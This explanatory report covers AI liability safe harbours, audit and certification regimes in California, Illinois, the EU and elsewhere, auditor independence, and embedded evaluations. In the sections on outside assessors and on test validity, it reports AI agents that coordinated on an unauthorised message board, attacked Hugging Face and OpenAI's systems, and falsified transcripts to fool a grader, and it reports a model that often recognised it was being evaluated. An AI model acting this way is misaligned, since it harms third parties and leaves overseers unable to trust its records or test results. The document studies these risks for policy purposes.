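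In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that applied only to developers. A victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This may have given developers little extra protection, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

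California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of 1 May, which still included the presumption. By January 2026, the bill summary in California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer mentioned it. TechNet, a trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no immunity, presumption or cap. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states only that an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. This sentence came from a July committee amendment, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It makes the fact of an audit relevant, whatever the auditor found. A developer could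 use a good result to show that it was careful, and a victim might use a bad one to show that the developer knew of a fault.

California's trial lawyers argued in 2025 that courts could already take good safety standards into account. The final wording largely keeps the law as they described it, so an audit gives a developer little extra legal protection.

### Whether the bargain is worth making

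Supporters of safe harbours stress that joining is voluntary. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praises an early version of the bill as a predictable framework that avoids heavy-handed regulation. Ball sees developers' choice of whether to join as a market test of private standards against ordinary liability. But victims have no say in that choice, and developers will join if it saves them money, so their joining shows little about whether other people are safer.

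Critics also expect standards to weaken or go out of date. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis predicts a "check-the-box" approach in which private certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. Ball answers that competing bodies can update their standards faster than a legislature can. The commission could also withdraw a lax body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer that body had certified and so give developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers.

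This threat works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. Fathom told the committee that perhaps a handful of organisations were qualified to certify AI, and that it was one of them. If most large developers used the same body, withdrawing its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, including firms that had done nothing wrong, so officials might well hesitate. Even if they acted, people a certified model had already injured would get nothing.

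A legislature could meet that last objection by making insurance a condition of liability protection. The Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear operators' liability is easier to defend because about $16 billion is available to compensate victims. Specialist AI cover like Armilla's is limited to $25 million, so victims of a large AI accident could rely on similar compensation only if developers pooled their own money or taxpayers guaranteed payment.

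## How AI certification and independent audits work

A safe harbour protects firms that meet a standard, so someone has to check that they do. Agencies that buy only from approved suppliers, and insurers that charge those suppliers less, need the same check. This check is called an audit. A certificate is a statement that a firm, product or model has passed an audit, though many audits produce only a report.

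### From a written standard to a certificate

Suppose the software company behind the bank's assistant wants a certificate to show to other banks. Somebody must first write a standard that can be tested. "The assistant should resist fraud" is too vague, but a standard could require that fewer than 1% of scripted attempts to trick the assistant into paying out succeed. An assessor who makes 300 attempts and sees none succeed can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts.

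Real fraudsters may also try tactics that are not in the script. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Next, an accreditation body checks that the assessor is competent and impartial. Each EU country has a national accreditation body, and Britain has UKAS. Anyone can sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer would have to investigate an unaccredited certifier as well as the product.

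The software company then gives the assessor access. The assessor can test the assistant's answers with an ordinary customer account, but needs internal records and interviews with staff to find out whether the company ignored complaints about those answers.

The assessor reports where the company falls short. In the usual system for certifying a company's procedures, the company must fix serious faults before it gets a certificate and can fix minor ones later under an agreed plan. Someone at the certifier who did not carry out the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it if the company stops meeting the standard.

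Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire automatically when one of those conditions changes. For example, if a developer replaced the model behind an AI assistant, the results of a fraud test on the assistant would expire at once, while a finding about how the company handles complaints could stand.

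### Four things an assessor can examine

| What the assessor examines | Questions about the bank's assistant |
|---|---|
| An organisation's procedures | Does the software company assess risks before each release, record incidents and give somebody the authority to stop a launch? |
| A product | Does the finished assistant, with its filters and payment limits, resist fraudsters and quote the current overdraft fee? |
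| A model | How often does the underlying model cheat or give in to manipulation, whatever product it is in? |
| A developer's safety claims | Does the developer monitor its agents and hold back models that fail its tests, as it says it does? |

The best-known AI certificate covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex to the standard. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

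ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often an AI system may be wrong. A software company could be certified even if its assistant misquotes one fee in 20, as long as the company measures the errors and deals with them as its own policy requires. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a bank using the assistant should check that it is included. Still, good procedures can continue to apply when the model is updated, whereas a product test covers only the version tested.

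A product test is most useful to the bank because it covers what customers will actually use. But the result may not apply to a second bank that lets the same assistant make larger payments. A model test is relevant to every product built on the model, but the tester does not know what each integrator will connect the model to.

Checking a developer's claims takes the most access. For example, no test of ChatGPT could confirm OpenAI's estimate of how soon its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face break-in. The outside researchers who spent six days on OpenAI's premises could better examine such claims.

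### How much an auditor takes on trust

Audits of the same developer can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much the auditor relied on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice |
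| AAL-2 | A view of risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A deeper examination that takes fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model behind the bank's assistant and read the developer's summary of its monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview staff and check which tests and training runs the monitors had covered. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure the developer had not hidden a project or supplied false records.

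The paper recommends auditing whole companies because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, as one did to Hugging Face. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Some of its authors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments or would benefit from more of them, so they have an interest in recommending audits. But the levels also make it harder for an auditor to oversell a quick check. A legislature that wanted to reward deeper audits with more legal protection could use the levels to define them.

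### The EU's rules for models and high-risk systems

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

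The European Commission supervises the developers, with no certifier involved, and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $13 billion in revenue, roughly what OpenAI earned in 2025, the maximum would be $390 million.

The duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other developers have to show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

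Under the safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk write a framework for managing those risks and send the Commission a report on each model. They must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

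High-risk systems, by contrast, need a conformity assessment. The bank's assistant would need one if the bank used it to judge who is creditworthy. For credit decisions and most other high-risk uses, the Act lets the provider do this assessment itself. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, so the mark on the bank's assistant would mean that the bank had assessed its own system. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need an outside check.

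A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard recognised by the Commission, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption. European standards bodies have been writing separate standards for the Act, but they missed their 2025 deadline, and firms complained that they could not prepare for rules whose details did not exist.

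The delay in the standards was one reason for the EU's 2026 "digital omnibus", a law that amends the AI Act. It postponed the duties for uses such as credit decisions from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. It did not postpone the main duties on general-purpose models. So for now, the EU can enforce safety duties on the developer of a general-purpose model, but not on a bank that uses the model to refuse loans.

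### Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, it requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

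The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, which includes keeping to its own framework. The developer chooses the commitments in that framework, so one that commits to little could still get a clean report. The framework must cover models used inside the company, so the audit would include internal tests like OpenAI's. It would not cover errors such as an assistant misquoting overdraft fees.

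The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid notes or copies. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any material departures from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, so a bank's software supplier, for example, could read about a model's developer before choosing the model.

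The maximum penalty under Illinois's AI safety law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Those amounts are less than 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue, respectively, even for the smallest developer the law covers. A published report with bad findings could easily cost a developer more than the fine.

California has written rules for AI auditors but has not required any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, one of two laws Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and procedures, but sets no date for designating the first IVO. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff,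 independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading statements or poor cybersecurity.

An earlier version of SB 813, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety. Amendments in August removed both. The agency will now decide who is fit to assess AI systems, and working groups will help identify the standards that assessors might use.

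The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it. The final law omits an earlier draft's ban on taking such a job for a year after the audit.

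AB 1405 requires each audit report to state what the auditor could not examine, which should help readers avoid mistaking a narrow audit for a full one. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet many of the law's requirements by following their profession's rules.

Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should have a framework for IVOs (Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026)). The law passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that also sponsored SB 813. The study's budget is $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)). If the study goes as planned, the Transparency Coalition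 expects a bill to license IVOs in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The coalition campaigns for such laws.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain has no law that requires AI audits or licenses auditors. In a roadmap from September 2025, the government chose to start with a code of ethics and an agreed list of skills for AI auditors. It decided against starting with certifying systems or accrediting assurance firms because it thought AI standards were too immature. British companies can still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The AI Security Institute tests models but does not certify them as safe.

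South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, supports voluntary testing and certification and ties certification to government purchasing. Firms that offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems for screening loan applicants, must make an effort to get certified in advance. Public bodies that want to use such AI must give priority to certified products. A developer can refuse certification and still sell to private banks, but it may lose government customers to a certified rival.

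### Why a firm seeks a certificate it does not need

Suppose a certificate costs the software company 50,000 euros a year in fees and staff time. The company expects 30,000 euros more profit from banks that buy only certified products. Its insurer would lower the premium by 10,000 euros, and its lawyers think that evidence of care would save an average of 15,000 euros in damages and legal costs. The benefits total 55,000 euros, so the certificate is just worth having, but it would not be if any one of them were missing. A government that wants more firms to volunteer may therefore need to add only one missing benefit, for example by accepting the certificate in its own tenders.

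*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that California has begun requiring AI vendors that want state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content. If the state accepted a report from an independent verification organization (IVO) as evidence that a vendor had addressed these risks, vendors would have a reason to pay for one.

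The certificate also has to be harder for a careless firm to get. If a careless firm would need another 40,000 euros of safety work a year to pass, its total cost would be 90,000 euros. It would not seek the certificate, so banks could tell the two firms apart. If both firms could pass at a cost of 50,000 euros, both would get the certificate and banks would learn nothing from it.

Fear of lawsuits may also push firms towards audits. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it. BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, warned that this could put "substantial practical pressure" on firms to get audits defensively. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit is not by itself evidence of fault. The final text rules out liability solely for failing to meet a standard, but it includes no similar protection for firms that were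 never audited. The pressure will probably be weak at first and grow if audits become common, because a jury may then wonder why a firm was not audited.

### The dispute over fragmented rules

BSA argued that California was setting up its own audit regime too early, while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, another trade association, told the Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes with different assumptions. A developer selling nationwide could then face several incompatible sets of "best practices" and pay more to comply without any gain in safety.

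Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act. He described the scheme as voluntary and flexible. The law also directs the agency to match existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits firms have already done for similar rules.

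The rules for the largest developers are not very fragmented so far. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident and the other two allow 72 hours, so a developer can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours. Levi and colleagues still see an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "a de facto national compliance standard". If two states required incompatible test methods, a developer could not satisfy both by following the stricter rule. California has not yet written its criteria, so TechNet's warning could still come true.

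A federal law could settle the matter, and Illinois has prepared for one by allowing its state agency to let developers comply through a federal rule that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft bill under which a federal centre would license IVOs and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. OpenAI also wants national requirements, but it supported both California laws in the meantime, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI is a member of BSA, so at least one member does not fully share the lobby group's position.

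Part of the disagreement would remain even under a single national rule. BSA prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, says the public cannot expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework" (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

BSA also thinks that legislators should decide which uses of AI need an outside audit before they set up a system for approving auditors. But TechNet and other business groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025 partly because AI auditors had no settled standards or professional oversight, and the new laws begin to provide both. Illinois's audit requirement starts in January 2028, the same month that California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before California's register opens. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" but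 does not license auditors, so developers may well choose their first auditors before any state has approved one.

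## Whether a certificate shows that a system is safe

Suppose the software company behind the bank's assistant shows the bank a certificate. The bank still needs to know whether the auditor was free to report a failure, whether careless firms could easily get the same certificate, and whether the tests resembled the assistant's real work. A certificate can mislead on any of these points, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

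### Auditors who depend on their clients

In most certification markets, firms choose and pay their own auditors, as leading AI developers in Illinois will from 2028. Suppose an auditor expects 500,000 euros in future profit from a developer and would lose all of it after a bad report. If the auditor issues a false clean report, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing its accreditation, worth 4 million euros. The expected penalty is only 200,000 euros, so the auditor gains by lying. If random rechecks raised the chance of being caught to 20%, the expected penalty would be 800,000 euros and the auditor would do better by reporting honestly. Alternatively, a government could choose and pay the auditor, so that the developer couldn't withdraw its business after a bad report.

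Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested these changes together on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and most of these plants hired a private firm for it. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

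The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

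| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of boiler dust that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors joining the scheme. Pollution also fell, by about a fifth of the normal spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

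Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay without rechecks would leave room for bribes, and with rechecks alone auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The package would be harder to use for AI. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions with the same equipment, and it could rerun a fraud test on the bank's assistant almost as easily, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a developer supervises its agents well. Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas Fathom thought perhaps a handful of organisations could certify AI. Finally, the plants cut their pollution because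 the regulator punished bad readings, while Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation.

Brundage and colleagues want AI developers and auditors to explore payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. For the largest developers, they propose a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Gujarat results support independent payment and rechecks much more than limits on how long an auditor may serve a client, because Gujarat already had such a limit and its audits were still unreliable.

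### What outside assessors may see and publish

An auditor that takes no payment from its client may still need the client's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. Stan (2026) adds in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

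METR used the credits to analyze more than a thousand very long records of what the agents did. It could not keep the credits as profit, so they gave it little reason to flatter OpenAI. But a nonprofit that cannot afford such work without a developer's help can investigate only developers that agree to help.

OpenAI's control over the terms was a bigger limitation. It set the dates that the inquiry would cover. The inquiry did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of these terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They write that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected their drafting decisions.

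The investigators still stand by their conclusions, and their report is critical. It describes about 1,200 agents that communicated through an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators also state that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided more. The inquiry was therefore useful, but the next developer could refuse one. A legal right of access would solve that problem, but paying investigators centrally would not.

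Developers have since offered outsiders longer stays. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, involving four organisations. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, also gives details of Anthropic's terms.

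| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk teams | What each team needs for an agreed task |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information |

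METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These rights matter because readers who know what an assessor could not see can discount its findings accordingly.

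OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

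A narrow assessment can still produce useful evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. But an assessor who finds a problem outside the agreed task may have no right to pursue it.

Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger, but Anthropic's other assessors, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may have trouble meeting the spirit of those criteria, because it has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients.

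Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of these people. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement seems the hardest to answer without a law.

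### Seals that attract the wrong firms

An honest auditor can still mislead buyers if its standard is easy to meet. Careful firms may then gain little from a certificate, because customers already trust them, while dubious firms have more to gain by looking respectable.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this pattern among websites. In the 2000s, many sites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions of what they did. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular sites. He judged each site's trustworthiness using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor, which signed up for emails to see how much spam arrived and checked downloads for spyware.

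Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 94.6% passed, compared with 97.5% of the others. The certified sites were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. A seal should make a buyer more confident only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

that is, if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did, so a buyer who saw the seal should have become slightly more suspicious.

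The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail. TRUSTe's membership seems to have worsened over time. None of the 28 sites it certified at the start of 1998 later failed the tests, but 3.4% of its members in January 2006 did. Edelman had no record of how the sites had behaved in earlier years, so this comparison assumes that good sites stayed good.

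TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims could be true even if the scheme attracted bad applicants, because a site that improved may still have been worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that consumers took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Buyers could easily make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only a company's procedures.

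A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, and it evaluated them in detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample failed, about 1%. That is too few to rule out luck, but BBBOnLine showed no sign of attracting worse sites. But the scheme was small. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed to new ones.

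Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and publishing complaints about certified sites. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. Both proposals are sensible, but his study did not test them. It mainly supports making certificates harder for bad firms to get.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) supports certificates despite such risks. It argues that publishing its own test results instead may hurt a careful company, because critics and lawyers can use a documented weakness against it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids the problem. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% expected companies with better AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as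 good.

Their argument explains why firms and investors want a certificate, and Edelman's study shows how that demand can reward a poor certificate. The danger is greatest where certification is voluntary and brings legal protection, because the firms most likely to face lawsuits then have the most reason to apply. Illinois avoids this self-selection by requiring every large developer to have an audit, although a clean report can still be wrong.

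### Tests that miss what matters

New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since 2023. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but they don't test whether it picks good workers or treats disabled applicants fairly. Employers also largely decide whether their tools fall under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18.

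The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites this law as an example of an audit requirement too narrow to change what employers do. It warns that badly designed assessments can miss the most serious sources of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public. The obvious remedy is to decide which harms matter before choosing the test, but this is harder for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses than for a hiring tool.

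Even a well-chosen test may fail if the model recognises it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

In the earlier example, 300 failed attempts to defraud the bank's assistant suggested that the true success rate of such attempts was below 1%, but only if the assistant behaves the same way in tests as it does with real fraudsters. Suppose it is more careful when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of the attempts. Only about 12 attempts would then show how it normally behaves, and 12 failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%.

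That is close to a worst case. A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving any differently. If it suspects tests just as often in ordinary use, its good behaviour may continue there. The British figure also comes from tests of alignment, which may be easier to recognise than a test that imitates a fraudster's message. But an assessor who does not know how far suspicion changes a model's behaviour cannot tell how far to trust its good results.

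Apollo Research proposes examining models throughout their development. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo benefits from this kind of work, but the argument is strong for that incident, because OpenAI's commercial controls could make such attacks far rarer, so a test of the finished product might have looked reassuring. In a four-month pilot, a team of six from Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether models try to do so when OpenAI uses them internally. Until the team reports, there is little evidence of how much more such access reveals.

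Assessors with full access to records can still be misled. The agents in the Hugging Face incident believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to alter those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Auditors therefore need logs that the model cannot change and time to check the work of their own AI agents.

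METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, shows that a simple pass can hide both the reasons a system is low-risk and weaknesses in the evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

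A certificate reading only "low risk" would have been consistent with METR's best guess but left out nearly everything a buyer or regulator needed to know. METR had also seen examples withheld from the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR published this criticism five days after Anthropic announced its team's new access, which is also some evidence against Gyges. METR had likewise read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its March review described what the public version left out (METR, 2026).

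### Results that go out of date

METR's conclusion depended on the limits of the models Anthropic had in July. By November Anthropic had introduced new models, including Mythos 5.2, so the finding needed to be reassessed within weeks of publication. Smaller changes can matter too. If a developer changes its model or the controls around it every six weeks, a yearly test describes the version in use for only about 12% of the year.

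Brundage and colleagues therefore propose different schedules for different parts of an audit. At regular intervals, auditors would examine in depth the things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new release or a serious accident would trigger another review, and automated tests would run continuously on whatever changes most often. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want evidence from systems in use, and point out that aviation and medicine already collect reports of accidents and side effects after a product is on the market.

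Continuous testing should catch some faults that a yearly test misses, but no experiment like the one in Gujarat has yet shown how well it works for AI. A developer could train its model to pass a test that is repeated every day. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them often, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat visited without warning.

Expiry dates also need enforcing. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had told consumers on its website that it rechecked every member annually, but had skipped the review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An AI certificate that expired automatically when the model changed would not depend on the certifier's diligence in the same way, but somebody would have to report the change. None of the six providers in *Auditing a Moving Target* guaranteed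 its customers advance notice, so the bank could go on relying on a certificate for a model it no longer uses.

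## Public funding, tax credits and prizes for AI safety

Purchasing rules, liability and certificates mainly reward firms for using existing safety methods, such as tests that auditors can run or safeguards that insurers can give discounts for. If firms do too little to discover new methods, a government can pay for some of that work.

### Research that rivals can copy

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on research and find a way to stop models hiding their mistakes. The method would be worth $4 million to that developer and to each of its four rivals, or $20 million in total. But if the developer published the method, its rivals could use it for free. The developer would spend $10 million to gain $4 million, so it would not do the research. It might do better by keeping the method secret and winning its rivals' customers, but then the rivals' models would go on hiding their mistakes.

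If the developer could patent the method and charge each rival $2 million for a licence, it would gain $12 million and the research would pay. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, suggests patents of this kind, which inventors would have to license to everyone at a modest price. However, a developer would find it hard to prove that a rival had used its training method, because the evidence would be on the rival's computers.

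Governments can also pay for AI safety work that lacks funding. The best way to pay depends on who can do the work and how well officials can describe the result they want.

| What is missing | Suitable instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research that no firm can sell | Grant | Officials must choose projects before anyone knows what works |
| Research that only a developer can do, on its own models | Tax credit | It also pays for work the firm would have done anyway |
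| A result that judges can define and measure | Prize | Entrants do what the scoring rewards and little else |
| A useful product with too few buyers | Advance purchase commitment | The buyer must describe the product before it exists |
| Small firms' access to computing or testing | Subsidised access | Some users could have paid for it themselves |

### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

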